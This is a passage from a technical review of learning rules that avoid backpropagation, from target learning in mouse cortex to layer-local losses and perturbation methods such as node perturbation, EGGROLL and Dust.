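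Max and colleagues add that nobody knows whether the finding extends beyond this kind of task. The mice had constant visual feedback about a quantity that depended on a few neurons. Ordinary movements depend on vast numbers of neurons, and the animal may learn only much later whether a movement worked.

### Telling backpropagation from target learning

Evidence that learning reduces errors can't show which learning rule the brain uses. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* points out that successful learning must, by definition, have changed the brain in a direction that reduces errors. Many rules produce such changes, so a useful measurement has to test a case where their predictions differ.

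Backpropagation and predictive coding differ in how feedback affects a neuron's firing before its synapses change. Under backpropagation, the chain's hidden activity stays at 0.5 while the error arrives, and rises to 0.7 only after the weights have changed. Under predictive coding, the activity first moves to 0.9, and after one weight update it reaches 0.54 without feedback from the output. An experimenter could therefore record neurons early in learning, with feedback present, and again later, with feedback absent. In target-based learning, the early activity should predict the later activity.

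Sander de Haan, Benjamin Grewe and colleagues have looked for this kind of difference. *Biological evidence that the cortex does not implement backpropagation* (de Haan, 2024) reports that apical input to layer 5 neurons in slices of mouse prefrontal cortex raised their firing rates and guided changes at their basal synapses. *Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex* (de Haan, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated networks of such neurons with recordings from the visual cortex of living mice. The recordings matched target learning better than backpropagation. The group defines target learning as learning to reduce the feedback that a neuron needs to reach its desired activity.

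These results count against a literal version of backpropagation, in which errors leave activity untouched, but they count less against approximations. In Max and colleagues' model, errors can change activity or leave it untouched, depending on how strongly the error compartment influences the cell body. In the wide networks that Innocenti and colleagues studied, activities also change before the weights do, and the weight changes still come close to the gradient. De Haan and colleagues mainly address how errors affect firing, which is a separate question from the direction of the weight changes.

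A modified version of the MIT task would make the direction easier to test. Backpropagation multiplies errors by the forward weights, while target propagation divides by them. With a single output, as in the original task, both methods split the correction among neurons in the same proportions, so the pattern across neurons can't distinguish them. A task with two outputs could distinguish them if one group of neurons strongly affected the angle of a pattern and another weakly affected its size, an arrangement that would resemble the two chains side by side. For equal errors, backpropagation would send the larger correction to the first group, and undamped target propagation would send it to the second. The experimenters would have to measure the size of the dendritic signals as well as their sign, which is difficult when the effects are as small as those in the original study.

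Other tests could show where in the circuit errors are computed. Max and colleagues predict that noise injected into layers 2 and 3 will disrupt learning far more than the same noise in layer 5, and that blocking the connections from layers 2 and 3 to layer 5 will remove the local teaching signal. In models where the dendrite computes the errors, learning should instead fail when local inhibition no longer matches the feedback. To test whether credit passes from one area to another, experimenters could record and silence the fibres from a higher area to the tuft while a mouse learns. They could then check whether the signals at individual neurons predict later changes in those neurons' synapses.

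## Training each layer on an objective of its own

In the circuits above, an error, a target or a change in activity has to travel back from the output to the earlier layers. A layer with its own loss changes its weights to lower that loss and passes its activities forward, so it needs no signal from later layers and doesn't have to wait for them. The risk is that the layers won't work together, because, as *Local learning is all you need* (2026) points out, no mechanism ensures that a weight change at one level also benefits the others.

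### A classifier on every layer

The most direct local loss is the network's own task. In greedy layer-wise training, each layer learns to make the right answer easy to read from its activities. Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, build a network this way:

1. Put a small temporary classifier on top of the first layer, and train the two together to predict the labels.
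2. Freeze the layer's weights and remove the classifier.
3. Add the next layer, feed it the frozen layer's output, give it a new classifier, and repeat.

The classifier on the last layer stays and gives the network's answer.

Suppose the hidden unit in the chain has a temporary readout with a weight of 1. The readout predicts 0.5 and the desired output is 2, so the error signal is −1.5 for both the readout and the hidden unit. A step of size 0.1 raises the first weight from 0.5 to 0.65. Backpropagation raised it to 0.7 using the second weight, which this calculation doesn't need.

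Belilovsky and colleagues reached 88.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with five layers and linear classifiers. End-to-end training, in which all layers learn together from one loss at the output, reached 89.7%. On ImageNet, an eight-layer version scored 58.1%, slightly above AlexNet's 56.5%. They then put two extra hidden layers inside each temporary classifier. An 11-layer network, VGG-11, reached 67.6% this way and 67.9% with end-to-end training.

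This training is local by layer but not by synapse, because errors still reach each layer through its classifier's own weights. In the version that nearly matched end-to-end training, errors crossed two hidden layers before they reached the layer whose weights would be kept. Labels also have to reach every layer, so in a brain, every area would need its own copy of the desired output.

### The forward-forward algorithm

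Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm (2022) does without the attached classifiers. Each layer has a score called goodness, in the original version the sum of its squared activities:

G = Σⱼ aⱼ²

The layer learns to have high goodness on real data and low goodness on "negative" data. For classification, the real data can be images combined with their correct labels, and the negative data can be images combined with wrong labels. To classify a new image, the program combines it with each label in turn and picks the label that gives the highest total goodness across the layers.

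Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, write the loss for each layer as

−log σ(G_real − θ) − log σ(θ − G_negative)

Here θ is a threshold, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If p = σ(G − θ) is the layer's estimate of the probability that an example is real, gradient descent gives these weight changes:

Real data: Δwⱼᵢ = 2η (1 − p) f′(zⱼ) aⱼ aᵢ

Negative data: Δwⱼᵢ = −2η p f′(zⱼ) aⱼ aᵢ

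For common activation functions, this change is Hebbian on real data and reversed on negative data, and it shrinks as the layer gets better at telling the two apart. With a threshold of 1, the chain's hidden unit has a goodness of 0.25 and p is about 0.32. A step of size 0.1 raises the first weight by 0.068 if the example is real and lowers it by 0.032 if it is negative.

Everything in the rule is available at the connection except p, which depends on the whole layer's activity and is the same for all its units. The rule doesn't need weights copied from other connections. The network receives the label with the input, so the hidden activities carry information about the desired output, unlike in the stacked local rules that Baldi and Sadowski ruled out. But the method isn't local in phase, because every layer needs a signal that indicates whether the current example is real or negative.

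*Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (Yousefiramandi, 2026) reports that the original forward-forward algorithm scored roughly 54–59% on CIFAR-10. Performance depends heavily on the network's design. In the paper's own tests, forward-forward training reached 29.9% on a standard convolutional network, where backpropagation reached 90.1%. Forward-forward training reached 89.0% on a network designed for it.

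Yousefiramandi also tested one explanation for the remaining gap. In some versions, each block of layers adds the goodness from earlier blocks to its own. If the earlier blocks have already separated real from negative data, the later ones have little left to learn from. For example, if the earlier blocks' combined goodness is already 5 points higher for real data, the learning signal for a block that can't yet tell the two apart is about 75 times weaker. Removing this effect made the deepest block up to 45 times better at separating them, but it changed the network's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the effect is real but doesn't explain the gap.

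Several of the strongest recent versions have dropped negative data. *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu, 2026) computes squared activities for different regions of the image and for learned mixtures of features. A linear classifier on each layer then predicts the label from these numbers, which makes the method a form of greedy layer-wise training. The network combines the predictions of all the layers to produce its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent. ImageNet-100 contains full-size images from 100 of ImageNet's categories.

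| Task | Layers | Local training | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 70.8 | 70.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 16 | 50.3 | 54.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | 16 | 73.0 | 87.6 |

The match on CIFAR-100 doesn't carry over to larger images. The Tiny ImageNet baseline is also beatable, since *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026) cites 61.8% for backpropagation on that dataset and 49.9% for its own local method. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026) reports 91.8% on CIFAR-10 but only 49.4% on ImageNet-100. It describes many of the improvements to forward-forward, such as combining the answers of several layers, as partial substitutes for the signal that backpropagation sends between layers. That seems right, since each improvement gives the layers more supervision or lets the final answer bypass weak layers.

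The gap is wider for language models. Wu and colleagues trained transformers of several sizes to predict the next piece of text, using backpropagation, a separate classifier on every layer, or forward-forward. The table gives perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses among, so lower is better.

| Parameters | Layers | Backpropagation | Classifier on every layer | Forward-forward |
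|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 2 | 138 | 166 | 516 |
| 30 million | 6 | 48 | 64 | 275 |
| 124 million | 12 | 28 | 42 | 258 |

Training each layer with its own classifier gave a perplexity 1.2 times backpropagation's in the smallest model and 1.5 times in the largest. For forward-forward, the ratio rose from 3.7 to 9.2. All the models were tiny by current standards. The larger ones were also deeper and trained on more text, so the experiment doesn't show whether size, depth or the amount of text widened the gap.

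### Local objectives without labels

A layer can learn without labels from the structure of its input. It can learn to predict its activity a moment later in a recording, or for a neighbouring patch of the same image. The loss can require it to pick out the true neighbour from among unrelated patches, which stops it from giving the same response to everything. Greedy InfoMax, which Löwe and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains separate modules this way without passing gradients between them.

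Another local objective, the Barlow Twins loss, compares a network's responses to two altered copies of the same image. It trains each output unit to respond alike to both copies and different units to carry different information. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (Mansur and Zylberberg, 2026) uses this loss to train convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, either end to end or one layer at a time. It then classifies each test image by finding the training images that produce the most similar activity in the network.

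Greedy training gained much more from width than end-to-end training did. Making a four-layer network 32 times wider raised its accuracy by 14.8 points with greedy training and 8.0 with end-to-end training. At that width, greedy training ended with higher accuracy in all three runs. In the run reported in detail, its accuracy peaked at 78.3% and stayed there, while end-to-end training peaked at 77.4% and fell back to 75.4%. In eight-layer networks, greedy training trailed by about 12 points at the normal width and by very little at 16 times that width.

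Mansur and Zylberberg chose the training settings to suit end-to-end training, so a poorly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain the result. But in the widest four-layer network, greedy training had both higher accuracy and a higher Barlow Twins loss than end-to-end training. It was worse at minimizing the loss that both methods were trying to reduce, and it did better on the test because a lower loss no longer meant better classification. The result doesn't show that greedy training can match backpropagation when the loss itself is what matters, as it is for a language model.

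### What an early layer throws away

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, found the main weakness of greedy training, which is that error rises as the network is split into more modules. They split a ResNet-32 into modules, each with its own simple classifier. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 7.4% with end-to-end training, 10.3% with two modules and 24.6% with 16.

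A linear classifier could separate the categories much better from the activities of the early modules than from those of the early layers in the end-to-end network. The later modules hardly improved the separation, while the later layers of the end-to-end network kept improving it. Belilovsky and colleagues saw a milder version of this. With linear classifiers, their networks improved fastest in the first layers and levelled off at a lower accuracy than networks with deeper classifiers.

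To find out why, Wang and colleagues estimated how much information each layer retained. For each layer, they trained one network to reconstruct the image from the layer's activities and another to predict the label from them. In the end-to-end network, information about the image fell gradually from layer to layer, and information about the label held steady. In the greedy network, both dropped sharply in the first few modules.

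A layer can improve its own score by discarding information that later layers need. In a small example, each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1. The feature x₁ takes both values equally often, while x₂ is +1 in 80% of examples, independently of x₁. The desired output is the product x₁x₂.

Suppose the first layer has one linear unit, and its local readout multiplies the unit's activity by a single weight. The best possible prediction is 0.6x₁, with an average squared error of 0.64. Giving x₂ any weight would increase the error, so greedy training removes x₂. The later layers receive only x₁, so they can be right at most 80% of the time, however many there are.

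If the unit computed 2x₁ + x₂ instead, its activity would be 3, 1, −1 or −3, a different value for each combination of features. A later nonlinear layer could then classify every example correctly by outputting +1 when the activity's absolute value is 3 and −1 when it is 1. But the local readout's average squared error would be 0.71, so greedy training moves away from this solution. End-to-end training can find it because the error at the output depends on x₂.

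A wider layer is less likely to lose the second feature. If two units compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, the readout can predict 0.6x₁ by giving each a weight of 0.3, and the layer still keeps both features. This may partly explain why width helped so much in Mansur and Zylberberg's experiment, although they point to differences in how the networks arranged the categories.

### Keeping more information, and what it costs

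Wang and colleagues' remedy, InfoPro, adds a second term to each module's loss. This term is the error of a small decoder that reconstructs the original image from the module's activities, so the module is trained to keep that error low while also helping its classifier. In the example, this penalises the unit for dropping x₂. The table gives error rates for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, where the rate with end-to-end training was 7.4%.

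| Modules | Simple classifier | Larger classifier | Larger classifier and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.3 | 8.7 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 11.5 | 8.6 |
| 8 | 21.2 | 14.2 | 11.4 |
| 16 | 24.6 | 16.2 | 14.2 |

With 16 modules, most of the improvement came from the larger classifier, which can use information that a simple one would miss. Switching to a classification loss that compares images with one another reduced the error further, to 12.8%, about half the error of plain greedy training but still well above 7.4%.

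Both changes make the method less local. The larger classifier sends errors through more layers, and the decoder sends them through its own weights as well. Each module also needs the original image as its decoder's target. InfoPro matched end-to-end training on ImageNet, with an error rate of 21.5% against 21.6% for ResNet-152, and used 41% less memory. But that network had only two modules, each with dozens of layers that learned by ordinary backpropagation.

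Another remedy is to let adjacent blocks overlap. In LoCo, which Xiong and colleagues published in 2020, neighbouring blocks share layers, so the shared layers also learn from the next block's loss. In the example, the first layer would receive a signal that x₂ matters as soon as the second layer's errors reached it. Those errors must pass backwards through the second layer's weights, so weight transport is needed again wherever blocks overlap, and the shared layers must also wait for the next block.

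The simplest remedy is to use larger blocks. Wu and colleagues divided a 12-layer convolutional network into blocks, gave each block a forward-forward loss, and used ordinary backpropagation within each block.

| Layers per block | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0 |
| 2 | 58.1 |
| 3 | 67.6 |
| 4 | 72.2 |
| 6 | 76.2 |
| 12 | 78.7 |
| Backpropagation with the usual loss | 85.7 |

With a single block of 12 layers, errors travel through the whole network, so the last seven points of the gap come from the forward-forward objective or the way the network was trained, not from locality. The other 26 points disappeared as the blocks grew. Jiang and colleagues found a similar trend on ImageNet-100, where blocks of four layers raised accuracy from 73.0% to 84.0% and used about half the memory of backpropagation.

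Wu and colleagues offer two further reasons for the loss of accuracy. When all the layers learn at once, each layer's inputs keep shifting as the layers below it change. Also, the deeper a layer is, the more similarly it tends to respond to different inputs, which leaves its updates with few independent directions. The proof of this second effect assumes that each layer's weights are random and independent of the other layers' weights, which isn't true after training. An experiment partly supports the second explanation. Evening out the directions within each update, much as Muon does, raised forward-forward's accuracy in a small network from 47.4% to 57.7% and backpropagation's from 77.6% to 79.0%, which left a gap of 21 points.

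### Searching for the losses automatically

People designed all of these local losses by hand. In November 2026, Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026), in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, described a way to search for them. For each layer, a program lists the simple expressions it can build by multiplying nearby quantities, such as the layer's inputs, weights and outputs. The sum of squared activities from forward-forward is one of these. The layer's loss is a weighted sum of all the expressions, and the search has to find the weighting:

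1. Start many small networks with random weights, and train every layer on its current local loss.
2. Measure the global loss that the networks should have reduced.
3. Work out how each coefficient in the local losses affected that result, adjust the coefficients, and start again with new networks.

The third step backpropagates through the whole training process, which is up to 500 updates long. Finding the rule therefore requires backpropagation between layers, even though the rule itself doesn't use it.

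Perin and colleagues can also set how many layers away a layer can get information from. In their main classification test, a layer could use quantities from itself and the next layer. The networks had three layers, with 16, 16 and 5 units, and their input was the middle row of pixels from a handwritten digit. The search used the digits 0 to 4, and the test trained new networks on 5 to 9. The table gives the final loss on three tasks and includes a comparison in which backpropagation trained only the later layers, leaving the early ones random.

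| Task | Backpropagation | Discovered losses | Early layers left random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying digits | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Reconstructing the input | 1.27 | 1.90 | 3.35 |
| Matching altered copies | 5.50 | 17.11 | 22.47 |

Training the early layers on the discovered losses beat leaving them random every time, so these layers learned something that helped the later ones. In classification, the discovered losses gave 67% accuracy, compared with 71% for backpropagation and 63% for a random first layer. However, fixing the first layer to the main directions of variation in the data gave 68%, and a purely Hebbian rule can find those directions without labels.

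The formulas are short enough to read, and the first layer's loss in the classification task includes terms with the second layer's weights and activities. Perin and colleagues suggest these terms may replace backpropagation's backward pass, but a synapse in the first layer would have no access to the second layer's weights. When each layer's loss could use only information from that layer, classification got clearly worse but reconstruction didn't, which fits the theoretical limit on stacked local rules. Losses that could use information from the whole network did worse than those limited to two layers, even though the search could then have recovered backpropagation, so the search itself is still unreliable.

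Training was sensitive to its settings, and the classification rule performed worse and less stably in a network with a wider first layer. A related search for weight-update formulas, *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules* (2026), beat the best tuned baseline in 25 of 30 tests. The five failures were concentrated in its largest network.

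## Learning from random perturbations and one broadcast score

With a local loss, a layer doesn't have to wait for errors from above, but most versions that work well need labels, a small classifier or a decoder at every layer. Learning by random perturbation requires much less of each unit. Each unit adds a little noise to its own activity, and the whole network then receives a single number that measures how much better or worse the result became. Each unit then changes its weights to reproduce the effect of its noise if the result improved, or to do the opposite if it got worse.

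### From a nudge to a gradient

In the chain, raising the hidden value from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the output to 1.2 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.32. Lowering the hidden value to 0.4 gives an output of 0.8 and a loss of 0.72. The loss therefore changes by −0.4 as the hidden value rises by 0.2, a slope of −2, which is the error signal that backpropagation computes for the hidden unit. Measuring the slope this way requires no copy of the second weight, because the change in the hidden value passes through that weight on its way to the output.

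Nudging units one at a time would take too long in a large network, so node perturbation nudges them all at once. It adds a random number ξⱼ, with mean zero and variance σ², to every unit's input, and then changes each weight by

Δwⱼᵢ = −(η/σ²) (L_noisy − L) ξⱼ aᵢ

Here L is the loss without noise and L_noisy is the loss with it. If the noise is small, each unit shifts the loss by its error signal times its noise, so

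L_noisy − L ≈ Σₖ δₖ ξₖ

We find the average weight change by multiplying this sum by ξⱼ and averaging over the noise. The random numbers are independent, so the average of ξₖξⱼ is zero when k ≠ j and σ² when k = j. The only term left is σ²δⱼ, and the average change is −ηδⱼaᵢ, the same as under backpropagation.

Weight perturbation adds a random number ψⱼᵢ to every weight instead:

Δwⱼᵢ = −(η/σ²) (L_noisy − L) ψⱼᵢ

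The same argument shows that its average is −η times the gradient.

Node perturbation is a three-factor rule whose third factor is the same for every unit. It needs no return connections, copied weights or slopes, so it also works when part of the system has no useful derivative. But each unit has to store its noise and its incoming activity until the score arrives. The system also needs the noise-free loss for comparison, which it can get either by running the same example twice or by tracking the usual score.

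### Why the noise grows with the network

The estimates are right on average, but one from a single trial can be badly wrong. The table shows estimates for the chain when both units receive noise of +0.1 or −0.1. Each unit estimates its error signal by dividing the change in the loss by its own noise.

| Hidden unit's noise | Output unit's noise | Change in loss | Hidden unit's estimate | Output unit's estimate |
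|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.255 | −2.55 | −2.55 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.095 | −0.95 | 0.95 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.105 | −1.05 | 1.05 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.345 | −3.45 | −3.45 |
| Average | | | −2 | −1 |

The output unit's estimate has the wrong sign in two of the four cases, because the hidden unit's noise affects the loss twice as much as its own. With small noise of this kind, the estimate for unit j is

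δⱼ + Σₖ≠ⱼ δₖ ξₖ/ξⱼ

The sum is interference from all the other units. If a network has n units with error signals of similar size, the interference is typically about √n times the signal. Averaging over about n trials brings it down to the size of the signal.

Werfel, Xie and Seung (2003), in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, calculated how much this slows learning in a linear network with N inputs and M outputs that learns to imitate another. When each method uses its best learning rate, node perturbation, which adds noise to the M outputs, is slower than gradient descent by a factor of about M. Weight perturbation, which adds noise to all MN weights, is slower by a further factor of N. For the networks in their simulations, with 20 inputs and 25 outputs, the two methods are therefore about 25 and 500 times slower than gradient descent. For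 a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, they would be about a thousand and a million times slower.

Perturbing one weight at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because although each weight could learn roughly MN times faster, the MN weights would have to take turns.

The slowdown comes from a limit on the step size. Werfel and colleagues found that with equal and sufficiently small learning rates, error falls at the same rate under all three methods. Most of a noisy weight change is at right angles to the gradient, and that part hardly affects the error until the steps get larger. When they raised the learning rate in a small nonlinear network with one hidden layer, weight perturbation broke down first, then node perturbation.

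This arithmetic seemed to rule out training large networks this way. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) explain in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding* that a model with ten times as many weights needs ten times as many perturbations per update to keep the same relative accuracy. Testing each perturbation also takes about ten times as much computation, so one update takes about a hundred times as much.

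But Werfel and colleagues described a worst case, in which every direction matters equally. If the inputs vary mainly along a few directions, the problem has fewer effective dimensions and perturbation does better. They also note that node perturbation can rival gradient descent in very large networks with few outputs. In 2022, *On the Stability and Scalability of Node Perturbation Learning* reported that little was still known about how the method scales.

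A network may also learn from gradient estimates that are still inaccurate. Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms*, studied perturbation as a way to train physical chips. The time needed to estimate the gradient grew in proportion to the number of perturbed quantities, as the theory predicts. The time the network needed to reach a given accuracy did not scale as simply, and was often much shorter.

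Node perturbation isn't always better than weight perturbation, even though a network has far fewer units than weights. In a task that lasts many time steps, node perturbation usually draws new noise for every unit at every step, whereas weight noise can stay fixed for the whole trial. For a recurrent network with 100 fully connected units, a trial of 1,000 steps then takes 100,000 random numbers with node perturbation and 10,000 with weight perturbation, one for each weight. *Weight Perturbation Learning Performs Similarly or Better than Node Perturbation* (Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer, 2022) reports the result in its title for broad classes of tasks that extend over time.

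*Effective Learning with Node Perturbation in Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) reduces the interference in another way, by removing correlations between the activities of units in each layer. This makes it easier to tell which unit caused a change in the score. Learning became orders of magnitude faster and rivalled backpropagation in some settings. However, removing the correlations requires the units in a layer to exchange information, so the rule no longer depends on the broadcast score alone.

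### A broadcast reward with feedback from the chosen action

A network can keep the broadcast score and use feedback connections to identify the units it applies to. In Pozzi, Bohté and Roelfsema's *Attention-Gated Brain Propagation* (2020), the network chooses one of its output units as its answer. It receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, but it isn't told the correct answer. The chosen unit's activity serves as a prediction of the reward. The reward prediction error is the actual reward minus this prediction, and the paper suggests that chemicals such as dopamine could broadcast this error to every synapse.

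The chosen output then sends a signal of 1 back through the network, while the other outputs send nothing. The feedback φ that reaches hidden unit j is

φⱼ = Σₖ wₖⱼ f′(zₖ) φₖ

and the weight change is

Δwⱼᵢ = η × (reward prediction error) × φⱼ f′(zⱼ) aᵢ

In backpropagation, the backward signal contains both the size of the error and each unit's influence on the output. Here the error is broadcast separately, and the feedback carries only the influence. Suppose the chain's output of 1 is the predicted reward and the actual reward is 2. The prediction error is 1, and the feedback at the hidden unit is 2 × 1 = 2. A learning rate of 0.1 raises the first weight by 0.2 and the second by 0.05, as in backpropagation.

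With several outputs, the network learns about only one of them per trial. Suppose the outputs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the second category is correct. Backpropagation with a squared-error loss pushes the outputs by −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1. If the network chooses the first category, the attention-gated rule pushes them by −0.6, 0 and 0. Trying every category once before changing the weights would give backpropagation's update. The randomness now comes from the choice of output, so it doesn't grow with the number of hidden units.

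Pozzi and colleagues tested the rule on networks with up to eight hidden layers. An epoch is one pass through all the training images.

| Task | Attention-gated accuracy (%) | Backpropagation accuracy (%) | Attention-gated epochs | Backpropagation epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.88 | 88.48 | 105 | 97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.58 | 63.39 | 218 | 101 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 47.50 | 47.35 | 328 | 101 |

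The paper puts the slowdown at a factor of 1 to 3.5, but it was about 5.3 in one of the paper's own tests. In that test, a network without shared weights, which is closer to a brain than a convolutional network is, needed 229 epochs on CIFAR-100, compared with 43 for backpropagation. This is still far smaller than the slowdown by a factor of hundreds or thousands that pure perturbation can involve.

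This method requires weight transport, although the paper suggests that forward and feedback weights might match between columns of cortex (small groups of neighbouring neurons) even if they don't match between individual cells. The result therefore shows that trial and error can supply a good enough error signal at the output. Each unit still needs its own feedback, like the neuron-specific signals in the mouse experiment, to learn how much it contributed to that error.

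### A million noisy copies

Evolution strategies are a form of weight perturbation that tests many versions of a network at once. Each version, or population member, has the same weights plus its own noise. The program scores all of them and moves the shared weights by the average of their noise, with each member's noise multiplied by its score. If E is the noise added to a weight matrix and S(E) is the score of the network that has it, the gradient of the score is approximately

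(1/σN) Σ Eₙ S(Eₙ)

where N is the size of the population and σ is now the scale of the noise.

The members can run in parallel, but each needs its own copy of the noise for every weight, and moving that much data slows a graphics processor badly. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which needs far fewer random numbers. In the simplest case, it draws one for each input unit and one for each output unit of a layer, then multiplies the two to get the noise on the connection between them. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs 2,000 random numbers per member instead of a million. The total update can still change the weights in any direction because it averages many of these noise patterns. For models with billions of weights and large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution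 strategies.

In the main language test, Sarkar and colleagues trained a recurrent network whose arithmetic used only 8-bit whole numbers, so backpropagation had no gradient to follow. They increased the population from 2 to 1,048,576 while using only 16 pieces of text per update. The largest population reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by backpropagation. The two networks had different designs, and the transformer used plain gradient descent, which trains transformers poorly, so this isn't a fair comparison of the learning rules. The result does show that a very large population can train a language model from scratch even when no gradient exists.

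Adapting an existing model takes far fewer perturbations. Sarkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single random direction per update was enough to fine-tune large language models about as well as ordinary training. This likely works because a trained model needs to change in only a few useful directions. Werfel and colleagues allowed for this exception to the variance argument, which would otherwise make the method look hopeless for models with billions of weights.

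Chaubard and colleagues instead reduced the noise by splitting the model into separate recurrent networks, each trained on its own group of texts with its own score, so the noise in one network couldn't affect another's score. They prove that with N equal parts, the relative variance falls to about 1/N. They compared models with 8.44 million weights after about 150 hours of GPU time. A model in two parts reached a loss of 1.76 nats per byte (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 2.00 to 2.11 for undivided models trained by a similar method and 2.21 for EGGROLL. In a stricter test that held everything else fixed, giving four parts separate scores instead of a combined one lowered the loss by only 0.035 after 1,000 updates. Splitting also prevents the parts from learning shared features from each other's texts.

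### Dust: separate noise for every token

*Dust* (Dahal, Mandal and colleagues, October 2026) returns to perturbing activities, as a way to train transformers on text without a backward pass. A transformer processes a passage as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention layers let each token draw on earlier ones. The same weights process every token, and the model predicts the next token at each position, so each position has its own loss. If every token gets its own noise, a single pass over thousands of tokens therefore tests thousands of perturbations and returns thousands of scores. EGGROLL perturbs the weights instead, so each member of its population has the same noise for all the tokens it reads.

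The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *不用反向传播，也能预训练Transformer，Jeff Dean投的这家公司出成果了*, describes the steps:

1. Run the text through the network without noise and store the results.
2. Choose one type of layer and add independent random noise to its outputs at every token.
3. Reward each token's noise according to how much the loss fell at that token and at later ones, with later tokens counting for less.
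4. Repeat with fresh noise, and average the noise weighted by its rewards. The result is an estimate of the layer's error signals at each token.
5. Multiply these error signals by the layer's inputs, as backpropagation does, and pass the result to an ordinary optimiser.

Perturbing one type of layer at a time limits the interference between layers. The population is the number of random draws used for each update, so a larger population takes more computation.

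Dust reached a lower loss with 64 draws than EGGROLL did with 16,384 population members. Dahal and colleagues estimate from extrapolated curves that Dust is 1,000 to 10,000 times as efficient as a transformer version of EGGROLL. With plain gradient descent and large populations, Dust matched backpropagation and in several settings beat it, but it fell behind with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that is standard for language models.

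A model with 243 million weights did better than one with 2 million at most population sizes, even though the variance argument predicts that size should hurt. It didn't hurt partly because Dust perturbs activities, and there are far fewer activities than weights. Doubling the width of a layer's input and output quadruples its weights but only doubles the noise that Dust has to average away. This doesn't explain why the larger model did better, but Dahal and colleagues suggest that a larger network may offer more good directions to find.

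These results cover only a short stretch of training, at most 20 million tokens per run. That is less than one token for every ten weights in the largest model, whereas companies train language models on hundreds of billions of tokens or more. 机器之心 also reports that some of the wins over backpropagation come from fitted curves, not completed runs, and that Dust would need several orders of magnitude less compute to replace backpropagation. An outside group, SOTAAZ Lab, largely reproduced the comparison under plain gradient descent but found little difference between the methods. When backpropagation had a better optimiser or several passes through the same text, it was clearly ahead and used far less compute.

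### Could a single unit use Dust's rewards?

In Dust, the reward for one token depends on losses at later tokens, and an eligibility trace can handle this dependence locally. Suppose a later token's improvement counts for half as much with each step of distance. Each connection can keep a running record. At every token, it halves the record, then adds its new noise times its incoming activity. When a token's improvement in loss arrives, the connection multiplies the current record by it.

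For example, let the incoming activity be 1, the noise at three successive tokens 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, and the improvements 0, 0.02 and 0.04. The forward-looking rewards for the three tokens are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.04, and their products with the noise sum to 0.002. The running record is 0.1, −0.05 and 0.075, and its products with the improvements also sum to 0.002. A unit could therefore use the forward-looking rewards if it received one number per token, broadcast to the whole network.

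Other parts of Dust are harder for a brain to implement. Dust measures each improvement against a noise-free run of the same text. A brain might use its expected loss instead, but the signal would be noisier. Dust also needs an outside schedule to perturb different types of layer at different times. Its virtual population depends on a computer running thousands of tokens through the same weights at once, whereas a synapse would receive those trials one after another.

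Dust departs most from a single broadcast score inside the attention layers, whose internal parts don't learn directly from the losses at the tokens. Instead, Dust first estimates the error signals at the layer's output, then rewards noise inside the layer according to how it changes that output, given those errors. A unit inside the layer can't compute this score from its own activity. Something has to combine the estimated errors of many other units and send the result to the right place. As described, the procedure uses no derivatives or copied weights, but it does pass credit from one part of the network to the part before it, in an order the designer has to know.

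### The Noise speedrun

Q Labs, the laboratory behind Dust, then set up a public contest, which it describes in *Noise* (2026). Every entry must train the same 37.7-million-weight transformer on the same 10 million tokens of web text, in at most one pass. Entrants may not write a backward pass by hand or use software that computes derivatives automatically. One track rewards the lowest loss on held-out text, and the other rewards the shortest time to reach a loss of 4.2 (a perplexity of about 67).

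| | Dust at the start | After ten days | Backpropagation with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | 4.167 | 3.676 | 3.769 |
| Time to a loss of 4.2 | 1.76 hours | 1.6 seconds | not listed |

The winning entry reached a lower loss than backpropagation with Adam, but it also used a newer optimiser. Backpropagation with that same optimiser did better still, so the comparison with Adam overstates what the perturbation method achieved. Entrants achieved the 4,000-fold speedup partly by improving the estimates of credit, but also by splitting the work across graphics processors and writing faster low-level code.

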